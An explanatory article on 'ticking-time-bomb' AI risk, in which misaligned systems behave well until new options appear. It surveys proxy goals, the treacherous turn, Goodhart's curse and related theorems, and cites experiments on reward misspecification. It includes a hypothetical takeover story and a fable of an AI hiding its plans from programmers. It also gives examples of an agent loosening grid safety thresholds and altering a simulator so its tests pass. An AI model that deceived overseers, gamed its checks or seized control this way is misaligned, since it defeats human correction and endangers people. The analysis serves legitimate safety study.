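# Ticking-time-bomb scenarios: how AI systems that seem safe could become dangerous when progress gives them new options

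## The scenario and its parts

In a ticking-time-bomb scenario, AI systems behave well for years or decades and become dangerous only when progress gives them a new way to get what they seek. Until then, the systems pass their tests and society grows richer by using them. Philosophers and AI researchers have discussed the parts of this scenario for more than a decade, mostly under other names.

### Forty good years

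Suppose AI systems come to run most of an economy, including freight, power grids, hospital supplies, and the design of drugs and computer chips. Their developers train them by scoring their work. People check whether the medicine arrived or the bridge held and enter a score, and training strengthens whatever in the system led to high scores. The developers want systems that serve people well, but they unknowingly produce systems that seek high recorded scores.

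For forty years nobody can tell the two apart, because good work is the only way to get a high mark. A system that altered the record would be retrained within the week, and the systems also depend on people to mine copper, repair turbines and staff chip plants. Incomes rise, people live longer, and no serious incident occurs. Regulators cut inspections from weekly to yearly, which is reasonable given the evidence they have.

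Then a laboratory looking for a cheaper way to build houses develops machines that can make and repair almost anything from raw ore, including more of themselves. The systems could now use these machines to keep their own hardware running and fill the record with perfect marks for as long as the machines last. People no longer help with this, and they use electricity and occasionally enter a low mark. So the systems quickly take control of the machines, the grid and the record through equipment they already operate. The few engineers who notice find that every tool they would use to stop the takeover runs on the same systems.

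### What the story needs

The AI system in the story has a *proxy goal*, one that only approximates what people wanted it to pursue. Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written while he was a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes such a goal as reflecting properties that are correlated with the intended behaviour but separable from it, and gives two ways a system might acquire one. Developers may reward a stand-in, such as a rating or a profit figure, because what they care about is hard to measure. Or they may measure the right thing and still get the wrong goal, because much of machine learning selects systems for performance and gives developers little direct control over what the systems end up pursuing. Either way the system is *misaligned*, meaning that its goals would lead it to act against what people want in some situations,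 though in the story these do not arise for forty years.

An *option* is a course of action that an AI system can both think of and carry out, and a system's *option set* is all the options it has at a given time. A grid controller wired so that it could black out a city does not have that option if its planning never turns up the idea. A chatbot that can describe a coup but has no means of staging one does not have the option of a coup. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith traces an AI's options to its capabilities, its environment and its model of the world. Any of these can change while the others stay the same, so a system can gain options without becoming more capable. The housing laboratory changed the environment, and the systems only had to learn of the change to gain new options.

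A misaligned system does good work as long as every option that serves its proxy goal well also serves people well. People rely on the same arrangement in ordinary life. Carlsmith imagines hiring a contractor, Bob, who wants money for himself. The employer pays him for his work, keeps him away from the company's bank account, and relies on law and custom to make theft unattractive. They get along without sharing any deep purpose. If Bob then learns how to hack into bank accounts, he becomes more likely to consider doing so and to carry it out, even though his desire for money hasn't changed.

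Progress widens the option set, usually to everyone's benefit. Over the forty years of the story, the systems gain thousands of new options, almost all of them better ways to deliver medicine or maintain bridges. A *trigger* is a change in options, incentives or circumstances after which a system that behaved well no longer does. In the story, the trigger is an invention that lets the systems earn more marks on the record through some other course of action than through good service. A trigger could also be more ordinary, such as the closure of an office that used to check the record against the condition of the bridges.

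Developers cannot stage some possible triggers in advance, so they cannot yet observe how a system would behave after one of them. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith's examples are a genuine cure for cancer, the invention of nanotechnology, and the factoring of RSA-2048, a very large number of the kind that protects encrypted messages. He argues that developers have to succeed on the first try with each new set of dangerous situations, although getting the first one right would be meaningful evidence that the overall approach works.

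The scenario's last requirement is a society that cannot respond in time. If society could respond, the systems' change of course would be an expensive accident, after which engineers would cut the power, restore the record and retrain the systems. Much misaligned behaviour would go no further than that. Carlsmith's 2021 report gives the example of a system that should send electricity to two towns but, during certain storms, sends it to only one. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the system does not try to gain power or resist correction, and the damage stops there. In the extreme case, a system has what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. The forty good years lead to a broader condition that Carlsmith calls *global vulnerability*, in which people keep power only because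 AI systems do not seek it or are successfully prevented from taking it.

### With and without deception

The story leaves out what the systems were thinking during the forty years, and there are two quite different possibilities.

In one version of the scenario, the systems had nothing to hide. They had never considered a future without people because no such future was available. When the new machines arrive, a system planning next year's work compares ways of raising its marks, as it does every year, and a new one ranks highest. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes a dynamic that fits this version. Below some threshold of capability, an agent prefers to coordinate and trade with others, so it may seem to have their interests at heart. Above the threshold, it can get more of what it wants by other means. Its earlier cooperation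 need not have been a pretence.

The other version is the *treacherous turn*, in which a misaligned system deliberately behaves well until it can get its way despite opposition. The system works out, perhaps in year five, that it could earn high marks without benefiting people, and that developers would change its goal if they learned of it, so it behaves as they hope. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, compares this to King Lear, who divided his kingdom according to how warmly each daughter declared her love in public. The declarations were a performance that lasted only while it was useful.

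Whether the systems are deceptive affects whether inspection could catch the problem early. Before a treacherous turn, the system is already concealing its intentions, and a good enough inspection might discover this. In the version without deception, an inspector who could read every thought of every system in year thirty would find no plot, and a system that said it meant people no harm would be telling the truth.

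One system can also pass from the first condition to the second. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, illustrates this with a fable in *Context disaster*, a page on Arbital, a website of technical explanations. Programmers train an AI to produce smiles. At first it has few options and can only make people smile by doing its tasks well. Later it controls some simple robots and discovers that tickling people works too. The programmers are displeased and change its goal to exclude such smiles. As the AI comes to understand people better, it reads Wikipedia and realises that heroin would produce more "happiness", as its goal defines the word, than anything it has tried. But it remembers how the programmers responded to the tickling, so it doesn't give anyone heroin and behaves as reassuringly as it can, in order to produce more of this "happiness" later.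 The fable ends with every reachable galaxy turned into tiny computers that meet the definition.

Yudkowsky calls the fable extremely oversimplified, and the ending is there for effect, but the middle is instructive. The system discovered tickling innocently and in the open. It turned towards concealment because the correction showed it that the programmers would change its goal if they disliked the result. So whether a system deceives anyone may depend partly on when it finds a better option. It has a reason to hide the option while people can still stop it, but nothing to gain from hiding one it finds later. Yudkowsky's formal version uses a related condition to distinguish the two cases: whether the system, while still behaving well, already expects an outcome that people would regard as bad.

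Experiments on the deceptive version are still at an early stage. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme on hidden behaviours in AI models, describes an attempt to make a treacherous turn emerge on its own. The evaluation team used reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to train agents in simple environments where a signal or a second agent stood in for the human observer. No turn emerged, even though the rewards favoured one. The team could easily produce the behaviour by tampering with the training data or having the agents imitate examples. The failure of a turn to emerge on its own is slight evidence against the idea that one will appear wherever rewards favour it. It is weaker evidence about systems that can reason about their own developers, because agents in toy environments cannot form such a plan.

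### Where the idea comes from

The best-known source is Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines decades in which cars, robots and military drones come under AI control. Fatal accidents happen occasionally, and each time better software makes them rarer. People naturally conclude that the smarter the AI, the safer it is. A team then tests a far more general AI in a closed environment, sees its behaviour improve as its intelligence grows, and lets it out. Bostrom argues that the trend can be real and still reverse. As he puts it, "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". He named this reversal the treacherous turn.

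Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" broadly. It covers an AI that pretends to be cooperative while it gains strength, and also one that does not mind being switched off. The second kind might deliberately malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who study the failure think they have learned something and put more trust in a successor with a similar goal. The term also covers an AI that does not set out to deceive anyone. In Bostrom's example, an AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. It pursues that goal by giving helpful answers and making money until it is clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. If nobody can stop it by then, it goes ahead. Otherwise, it may hide the idea until nobody can.

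Later writers, including Yudkowsky, have mostly kept "treacherous turn" for deception. A second entry titled *Treacherous Turn*, by the Alignment Forum contributor plex, describes an AI that "has been pretending to be aligned due to its relative weakness". This narrower use is clearer, because "treacherous" suggests a deliberate plot. Yudkowsky calls the wider family *context disasters*, in which a system's results are good while it is weak or confined, and bad once it is more capable or less confined. The family includes a third type, in which heavier computation leads some part of the system in a strange direction. For example, an AI might reason sensibly while it considers only ordinary hypotheses, but let tiny chances of enormous effects dominate its decisions once it is clever enough to consider exotic ones. New options play little part in this third type, so it is only marginally relevant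 here.

"Ticking time bomb" is a description of the scenario, not an established technical term. Yudkowsky was not satisfied with "context disaster", and he asks readers on his page for a better phrase. The image of a bomb fits the long quiet period and its sudden end, but it is misleading about the mechanism because, in this scenario, no date is set, nobody intends the outcome, and the trigger may never come.

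### Dangers that look similar

The scenario does not depend on the familiar fear that one AI system will improve itself so fast that it leaves everyone behind within weeks, though such a jump would certainly widen the system's options and could serve as a trigger. Yudkowsky treats growing intelligence as the typical way for a system to gain options, but he allows that purely material capabilities could have the same effect. In the forty-year story, the systems are no more intelligent on the day they act than they were the day before. Carlsmith likewise puts less weight on a very rapid escalation of capabilities in his 2021 argument than some other writers do.

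Human misuse is also a separate danger, because the harmful aim belongs to a person. An AI system that obeys an order to help build a weapon may be working just as its user wants. Errors of competence are different too. Carlsmith considers an AI that tries to make money on the stock market and fails because it misjudges a share price. Its behaviour is unintended, but he does not call it misaligned, because it had the right objective and lacked the competence to achieve it. The danger from the systems in the story comes from their goal, which they pursue skilfully.

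In a ticking-time-bomb scenario, an AI can become dangerous even though its goal stays the same. Yudkowsky says of his fable that the same decision system produced a new problem in a new context. People who watch an AI behave well for forty years and then very badly will be inclined to think that it drifted or that somebody corrupted it. An AI's goals can change, but that is a different problem. An AI that rewrites parts of itself before it can foresee the consequences might end up with a different goal, and Yudkowsky lists this as a separate kind of failure. Carlsmith also advises designers to worry about altering a system's objectives when they upgrade it, and treats this as distinct from whether the existing system behaves well.

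The constant goal in the story is a simplification. Over forty years, developers would modify their systems and replace them many times. For the danger to last that long, each generation has to inherit or reacquire a goal that is wrong in some way developers don't notice. That is plausible if developers keep judging the systems' work by the same criteria, but much less plausible if their methods for finding hidden goals improve faster than the systems' options grow.

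## Why a goal that works well with few options can fail with many

An AI system with a proxy goal takes whichever option scores highest on that goal, so people find out that the goal is wrong only when the top option is something they would hate. A long list of options may include such an option even if a shorter list did not.

### Counting smiles

Yudkowsky calls this problem "more options, more problems". His simplest example, from the Arbital page with the tickling fable, starts with an early published proposal to teach AIs their goal by showing them pictures of smiling human faces. Suppose this produces an AI that seeks as many smiles as possible. As in the fable, it does good work while it is weak. Once it is powerful, it could stretch people's mouths with steel fingers, build lifelike models of smiling faces, or turn all the matter it can reach into smiley faces the size of molecules.

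The last of these options ranks first because it yields far more smiles from the same matter. Unlike a person, a molecular face can smile without a body, food or something to be happy about, none of which count toward the goal. Yudkowsky calls the general tendency *edge instantiation*. The highest values of a function often lie at the extremes of what is possible, and a wider set of options has more distant extremes.

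He also expresses the idea as inequalities. Let $V$ be the value that people place on an outcome, where zero is the value of what would happen if nobody ran the AI, and let $U$ be the outcome's value under the AI's goal. At an early time $t$, the AI can choose from a narrow set of policies, and its favourite, the one it expects to produce the most $U$, is $\pi_1$. At a later time $u$, it can choose from a wider set, and its favourite is $\pi_2$. People and the AI may have different beliefs, so they may expect different amounts of $V$ from the same policy.

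| Expected human value | More options, more problems | Treacherous turn |
|---|---|---|
| $V$ from $\pi_1$, as people expect at time $t$ | above 0 | above 0 |
| $V$ from $\pi_1$, as the AI expects at time $t$ | above 0 | **below 0** |
| $V$ from $\pi_2$, as the AI expects at time $u$ | below 0 | below 0 |

A treacherous turn differs only in the middle line. Before the turn, the AI already expects its present policy, which includes waiting for a better opportunity, to end badly for people. Yudkowsky refines this by splitting $V$ in time. The deceptive AI expects good results for people up to time $u$ but bad results over the whole future, so it passes any test that measures only results before $u$.

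In the bottom row of the table, the AI at time $u$ expects an outcome that people would regard as worse than never having run the AI, and chooses that outcome because $U$ is high. It isn't choosing by mistake or for lack of facts, so teaching it more about the world would not help.

These inequalities define the failure. How often it would occur depends on how $U$ and $V$ are related across all the options, and some simple cases are harmless.

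### Choosing the highest score

Suppose that $U = V + X$, where $X$ is an error independent of $V$. Let both $V$ and $X$ follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one, so that an average option is worth as much as not running the AI. If the AI picks the option with the highest $U$ out of ten, that option's score averages about 2.18, of which half, about 1.09, is real value and half is error. With 1,000 options, the highest score averages about 4.58, and again half of it, about 2.29, is real value.

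Statisticians call this the *optimizer's curse*. Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect some disappointment, even if the estimates are unbiased, because overestimated options are more likely to rank first. When an AI's goal takes the place of the estimate, Yudkowsky calls the problem Goodhart's Curse, after *Goodhart's law*. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its usual wording in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

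In this calculation, having more options leaves people better off despite the curse. As the options go from 10 to 1,000, the gap between the score and the value more than doubles, so $U$ becomes a worse guide to how good the chosen option is. But the value of the chosen option more than doubles as well. An AI that could see $V$ directly would get 1.54 from 10 options and 3.24 from 1,000, so the error takes away only part of the gain from having more options. The chance of choosing an option with negative value also falls, from 1 in 11 to 1 in 1,001. An imperfect goal and a growing list of options are therefore not enough to produce a ticking time bomb.

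### Rare errors of enormous size

The comforting result depends on the bell curve, which makes very large errors extraordinarily rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined what happens when errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the error gets larger. Financial returns are a familiar example.

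Suppose, in a cruder version, that one option in a thousand has a scoring fault that adds hundreds of points to $U$, by amounts that vary widely, while everything else stays as before. With ten options, there is about a 1 per cent chance that any has a fault, so the AI nearly always chooses sensibly. With 1,000 options, the chance is 63 per cent. With 10,000, several options will almost certainly have faults, and the AI will choose the one with the largest. That option's real value is about the same as that of an option picked at random, which is zero on average. So as the number of options grows, the value people receive rises for a while and then falls back to zero.

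Kwa and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the AI requires higher and higher scores, the expected value of the options it accepts returns to the average for all options. This happens because an extreme score is then most likely the result of a single very large error. If the error's tail is light enough and value has no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit.

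A common safeguard in training language models prompted their work. Developers train a second model on human judgements to score the language model's answers, and they subtract a penalty when the language model strays from its original behaviour. The penalty, called KL divergence, measures how far the probabilities of different outputs have shifted. If the errors in the scores are heavy-tailed, the language model could behave almost exactly as before but on rare occasions produce an output with an extremely high score. This could raise its average reward by any amount for almost no penalty, while its answers would be no better than at the start.

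Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two publicly available scoring models. The scores mostly followed something like a bell curve, though one test on random text was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring about those models, but it is little evidence about scores that developers might take from the outside world, such as trading profit.

Light tails are also not enough, because the error may depend on the value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which value follows the standard normal distribution and the score is noisy only for middling options. The error has a standard deviation of two when value lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. It averages zero at every level of value, so the score is unbiased. But an AI looking for a score of 6 will find a middling option with that score long before it finds an option with a true value of 6, because the middling option needs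 an error of only about three standard deviations. In experiments on trained models, optimizing hard for a learned score eventually made the answers worse, and Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is this kind of dependence between error and value.

Apart from those experiments, the failures so far only waste the AI's effort. They cause harm only if the options that $U$ overrates most are bad for people, and competition for resources can make them so.

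### What the goal leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The person gives a robot a goal that includes only some of these attributes. The robot can change all of them, and its only constraint is a shared limit on resources, so past a certain point, increasing one attribute means reducing another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot pursues its goal as far as the resource limit allows, and nobody revises the goal along the way.

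If this process settles down, every attribute that the goal leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. If one of them were still above that value, the robot could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute that the goal does mention, and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled down.

Their example is a service that recommends articles and videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. They value the sum of the four, but put only revenue and engagement into the goal, since well-being in particular is very hard to measure. Users' attention and the space on the screen are limited, which the model expresses by requiring that the squares of the four numbers add up to no more than 100. Starting with plenty of diversity and well-being, one possible path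 looks like this:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score on the goal | Total value to the designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The total rises at first because the robot moves resources from plentiful attributes to scarce ones. At the start, a little attention to revenue adds more than three times as much value as the same attention to well-being. By the second row the two are equal, and from then on each shift toward revenue loses more value than it adds. The robot continues because its goal doesn't include that loss.

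The designers in this example lose only about a fifth of their starting value because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. The main theorem shows that optimization can eventually push human value below any given level if some attribute outside the goal has a low enough floor. The theorem assumes, in effect, that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a result that is either impossible under the resource limit or undesirable to people. When this assumption fails, the robot can pursue at least one incomplete goal as far as possible and still return repeatedly to an acceptable level of value.

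Progress can give an AI system options with worse outcomes than any it had before. A recommendation service can make a community dull or spiteful, but a system that controls the food supply can do the same community far more harm.

Economists found a related pattern among employees in 1991, when Holmström and Milgrom proved that people with several tasks shift their effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies their framework to AI systems trained on learned scores and concludes that the distortion will grow without bound. How far the neglected attributes can fall would still determine whether the result is bad service or disaster.

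The most doubtful assumption in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is that the robot can trade any attribute for any other. For most of the forty years in the story, the systems cannot do this, because they need healthy workers to earn their marks, even though their goal does not mention anyone's health. The theorem starts to apply when the self-repairing machines arrive.

A second doubtful assumption is that the goal stays fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if people can replace the goal at regular intervals, choosing the attributes that matter most at the time, value can keep rising. This works only if the robot doesn't destroy resources for no gain, it lets people replace the goal, and the world changes slowly enough between replacements for people to react. Gradual progress over decades could meet the last condition, but an invention that can build almost anything from raw ore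 probably would not.

In a 2026 review, Neth questioned whether developers would leave anything out entirely, arguing that a goal might take account of everything people care about and still be simpler than what they want. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) address this criticism in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, where they prove a result about goals that include every attribute but weigh them wrongly. In their example, an AI runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some goals of this kind lead the AI to buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as it can, with satisfaction at zero.

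A badly weighted goal can lead to any point on the *frontier*, the set of combinations in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. The worst possible outcome is therefore the worst point on the frontier. This result is often milder than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, because an AI with such a goal never sacrifices one thing that people value without getting more of another.

### Why patches run out

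When an AI system does something harmful, the natural response is to forbid that action. The system then takes the highest-scoring option that remains, which is often similar to the forbidden one because similar options tend to get similar scores. Yudkowsky calls this the *nearest unblocked strategy*. He argues that forbidding the action blocks one expression of a tendency but leaves the tendency in place.

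In the forty-year story, developers might forbid the systems from altering the record. The systems could then take the next best option and feed false readings to the instruments that the record relies on. If the developers forbade that too, the systems might arrange for the most generous inspectors to get the most work.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more technical example. An electricity company uses a coding agent to maintain its grid software, and rewards the agent for keeping outages rare and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. So the agent loosens the thresholds, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. Outages become rarer while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. Marklund and colleagues accept that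 designers can usually rule out a particular failure once they have identified it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

Patching can work well when the options stay the same. If only a few options are bad, developers remove them one by one until the system prefers one that people like. When the options multiply, the old patches may not cover the new options. Yudkowsky adds that patches written for a small set of options will tend to miss the extremes of a larger set, because the developers patched only the extremes they could see.

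This argument is weaker when corrections generalise. A child punished for stealing apples may conclude either that stealing is wrong or that apples are closely guarded. A correction that taught an AI the first kind of lesson would also apply to new options.

### How close is close enough?

If patches cannot cover everything, developers might hope to get the goal nearly right from the start. Several recent proofs address how close to right it would have to be.

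Two theorems by Skalse and colleagues, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates in corrected form, show a sharp contrast between few and many options. A proxy is *unhackable* if no change of policy improves its score while making things worse by the true goal. For a finite list of policies, apart from a degenerate case, there is always a useful unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true goal. But if the policies form a continuous range, so that a system can adjust its behaviour slightly in every direction, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies equally, which makes it useless, or rank them exactly as the true goal does. Unhackability is a strict standard, though, because a proxy fails it even if the worst possible loss is trivial.

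Cross and colleagues ask when a small error in a goal allows a catastrophe, meaning that optimizing the goal leads to the worst possible state. They imagine a railway junction with two trains and two switches, which gives four possible states. People assign a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight on, 0.7 and 0.4 to the states in which one of them turns, and zero to the crash that happens if both turn. If an AI's goal matches these values in the first three states but gives the crash a value of 1, the AI will aim for the crash. One wrong value is enough for this however many states there are, unless people regard some state as perfect. If the possible states form a continuous range, the error can be as small and as rare as one likes. The proof starts with a copy of human values and, roughly, adds a very thin spike in value at the worst state.

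It would be odd for training to produce a spike in exactly that place. Cross and colleagues concede that their construction is not very natural and shows only that catastrophic goals exist. To estimate how likely such goals are, we would need to know which goals training tends to produce. But a goal with a spike would be very hard to detect, because it would give good results until the AI could reach the state under the spike.

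*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a more ordinary small error. People often want one thing because it leads to another, as they want money for what it can buy. The error is to give an AI a slight reward for the means as well as a large one for the end. In the paper's main example, the AI can stay where it is and collect the slight reward indefinitely, or try to move on and achieve the end. Staying gives it a higher average reward, so it never moves on. It's easy to imagine developers making a mistake like this, but one constructed example doesn't show how often it would be severe in practice.

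Marklund and colleagues approach the problem through information. They ask how many bits a goal must contain about people's preferences if a very capable AI is to pursue it safely. In slightly simplified notation, their answer is

$$\text{bits needed} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{p} \times D(s, b).$$

Here $s$ is the level of value that counts as safe, and $b$ is roughly the level that would result if the AI pursued a goal unrelated to human wishes. $D$ measures how different these two levels are, and $p$ is the highest chance that any particular outcome will turn out to be achievable.

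The factor $1/p$ is there because designers have to set the goal without knowing which outcomes the AI will be able to bring about. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, there are in effect a million possible option sets, and the goal has to rank a safe outcome highest in nearly all of them.

The minimum depends heavily on the numbers assumed. With $s = 0.5$, $b = 0.01$ and $p$ at one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, or 300 kilobytes, smaller than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure because they think the realistic numbers are far more extreme. They treat an outcome as a complete record of everything the AI will observe, which might take terabytes to specify, and estimate that a safe goal might have to cover millions or billions of such outcomes.

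Their first theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome tells the AI nothing about the value of any other. This seems too pessimistic, since an AI that has learned that people don't want arsenic in their water can presumably infer that they don't want cyanide in it either. A second theorem lets the AI generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement could remain just as large. But it still assumes that the AI learns nothing about one group from another. If AI systems can apply what they know about human preferences to very unfamiliar outcomes, the bound matters much less.

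### When more options do harm

Most new options don't change what a system does, because it acts only on the option it ranks highest. If the options are all of a similar kind and turn up in random order, the 1,001st has a 1 in 1,001 chance of ranking highest. As the list grows from 10 to 1,000, the top option changes only four or five times on average, and harm requires at least one of those changes to be for the worse.

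That becomes much more likely when the new options are unlike the old ones. In the earlier calculation, the AI's favourite of ten options was worth 1.09 on average. If we add 990 unfamiliar options that are just as good on average, but the goal's errors on them are ten times as large, the favourite will almost always be an unfamiliar one. Its expected value falls to 0.32, even though the goal is still as accurate on the original ten. The chance that the favourite has negative value rises from 9 per cent to 37 per cent. If the unfamiliar options are also worse for people by one unit on average, the expected value falls to −0.68, so the AI does more harm than good on average.

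Whether unfamiliar options are worse on average depends on how drastic they are. Marklund and colleagues assume that most of the outcomes a powerful AI could aim for are worth much less to people than the present state of the world. This assumption is plausible for large changes to the environment, since people can live well only within a narrow range of temperatures, foods and institutions, but there is no reason to believe it about smaller changes, such as new ways of building bridges.

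New options are harmless, and usually helpful, if the goal measures their value about as accurately as it measured the value of the old ones, with errors that are unrelated to that value and rarely enormous. They are also harmless if the system still has to look after people to achieve its goal, or if the new options don't affect anything the goal leaves out. Even a goal that would eventually fail can remain useful if people revise it faster than important new options appear.

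The same goal can be safe with one invention and dangerous with another. Better batteries would give an AI system that runs a power grid new ways to keep the lights on, and a goal that worked with the old batteries would probably work with the new ones. Machines that could replace the repair crews would also help keep the lights on, but the system would no longer have a reason to keep the crews alive.

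## Evidence from evolution and from AI systems

Humans and some AI systems have already gained options that they lacked when their goals formed. Human appetites evolved over hundreds of thousands of years, long before supermarkets and modern contraception existed. AI systems have gone through smaller changes of the same kind, first in experiments and then, in the summer of 2026, in incidents that affected real companies and people. A case is most informative about the ticking time bomb if a system keeps its goal, gains a new option, and behaves differently because of it. Few cases clearly meet all three conditions.

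### Human drives and reproduction

Natural selection preserves genes that get themselves copied, whether through children or through other relatives. Biologists call success at this *inclusive genetic fitness*. Hardly anyone wants fitness for its own sake. People want food, sex, company and comfort, and for most of human history these wants usually led to surviving children. A taste for sweetness drew people to ripe fruit, which kept them alive. Then chemists produced sucralose, an intensely sweet substance with almost no calories, and doctors began to offer reliable contraception. Many people took up both, which required no change in their desires.

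Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this history central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that selection rewarded one simple outcome but produced creatures who pursue many other things that used to go with it. An observer who knew only the outcome could not have predicted what those things would be, much less that people would invent sucralose. Training an AI system also keeps whatever internal machinery scores well, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to produce wants that are just as strange, and that match the developers' wishes only while the system has few options. In their view, just as people can now get sweetness without fruit, an AI that could reshape the world would satisfy its wants in ways that don't need people.

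*The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses junk food as its example. Sweet and fatty flavours were reliable signs of good nutrition until people learned to manufacture them.

Despite contraception, the human population has grown from a few million before farming to more than eight billion, largely because human intelligence also produced vaccines and fertiliser. By the standard of copying genes, technology has so far been very successful, but the trend may not last. According to the United Nations' 2024 population projections, women in more than half of all countries already have too few children to replace their parents' generation, and world population will peak in the 2080s at about 10.3 billion. New options first helped people to reproduce, and in many places they now help people avoid it. This has separated a drive from the reproduction it once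 served, but only slowly and partially.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objects that the analogy with evolution compares the wrong processes. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022) and *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he argues that selection acts on genes, which only set up a brain's learning machinery and some crude rewards. Experience then shapes what a person wants. AI training directly adjusts the connections that produce the system's behaviour, so it resembles a person's learning more than it resembles evolution. Pope also denies that modern people are ancient minds in new surroundings, since someone who loves ice cream today grew up eating it. He regards ancient and modern humans as two separate training runs, and the differences between them as poor evidence about how one finished mind would act when its options change.

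This objection works better for ice cream than for contraception. Millions of American women who were already adults when the pill went on sale in 1960 were taking it within a few years. They had wanted to have sex without another pregnancy before the pill existed, and they acted on that wish once they could. MIRI concedes that machine learning is much less random than natural selection, but maintains that both find simple solutions that work and then build on them.

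In a reply to the book, Carlsmith also objects that natural selection could not direct human motives towards inclusive genetic fitness, because people had no such concept until recently. AI systems first learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers start to shape their conduct. Training can more easily build on a concept that a system already has, although a system can understand honesty without caring about it. Carlsmith also complains that pessimists count the evidence unevenly. If a chatbot's bizarre outburst shows that alignment is hard, then good behaviour in unfamiliar situations should show that it is easier than it might have been.

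He nevertheless thinks it quite plausible that the motives of current systems would look alien if we understood them, although he argues that alien motives can be safe. Evolution is therefore one good example of goals diverging from the process that produced them when new options appeared, but it is little evidence of how often or how badly this would happen in AI systems. Natural selection also could not correct for falling birth rates within a century, whereas developers can retrain a model in weeks.

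### Experiments on small systems

The cleanest experiments used video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues trained an agent on levels where a coin was always at the far right end. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. In another game, the agent had to collect keys to open chests. Keys were scarce during training, so it made sense to collect every one. When the researchers supplied more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for.

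These agents were no longer learning when their surroundings changed, so their goals stayed the same. The goals they had learned fitted the training levels but not the new ones. The ticking-time-bomb scenario involves the same mechanism, but these agents were very simple, and the only consequence was a poor score.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied what happens when agents with a faulty goal become more capable. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: managing traffic, responding to a pandemic, dosing insulin and playing an Atari game. They trained agents that differed in neural network size, training length, observation accuracy and how finely they could control their actions. For five of the nine rewards, the more capable agents did worse by the true measure. In four of those five, performance fell suddenly once capability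 passed some threshold.

One of the sudden falls happened when an agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge smoothly, but those with larger networks learned to stop on the slip road and block it, because a few stationary cars lowered the average speed less than merging traffic would have. Cars already on the motorway kept moving quickly, but the cars behind the blockage were stuck. An engineer who had tested only the smaller agents would have concluded that average speed was a good reward.

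The experiment matches the scenario only in part, because Pan and colleagues trained each agent separately. The large network had never driven courteously, so the experiment doesn't show one system changing its behaviour when a new option appears. It does show that a reward can produce good conduct at one level of capability and bad conduct at the next, which matters when developers replace one generation of systems with another.

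Later that year, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a more gradual decline in language models, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Having people judge huge numbers of answers would have cost too much, so they used a large scoring model instead. They used its scores to train smaller, imperfect copies. They then selected answers by a smaller model's score and checked those answers with the large model.

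They selected answers in two ways. In the first, the language model wrote $n$ answers and the researchers kept the one with the highest score. In the second, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to get high scores. They measured how far each method had moved the answers from the original model's by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence that appeared earlier as a training penalty. The following curves fitted the true score, counted from its starting level:

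$$R_{\text{best of } n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how much the answers improve at first, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the scorer's errors overtake the improvement. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The second returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak.

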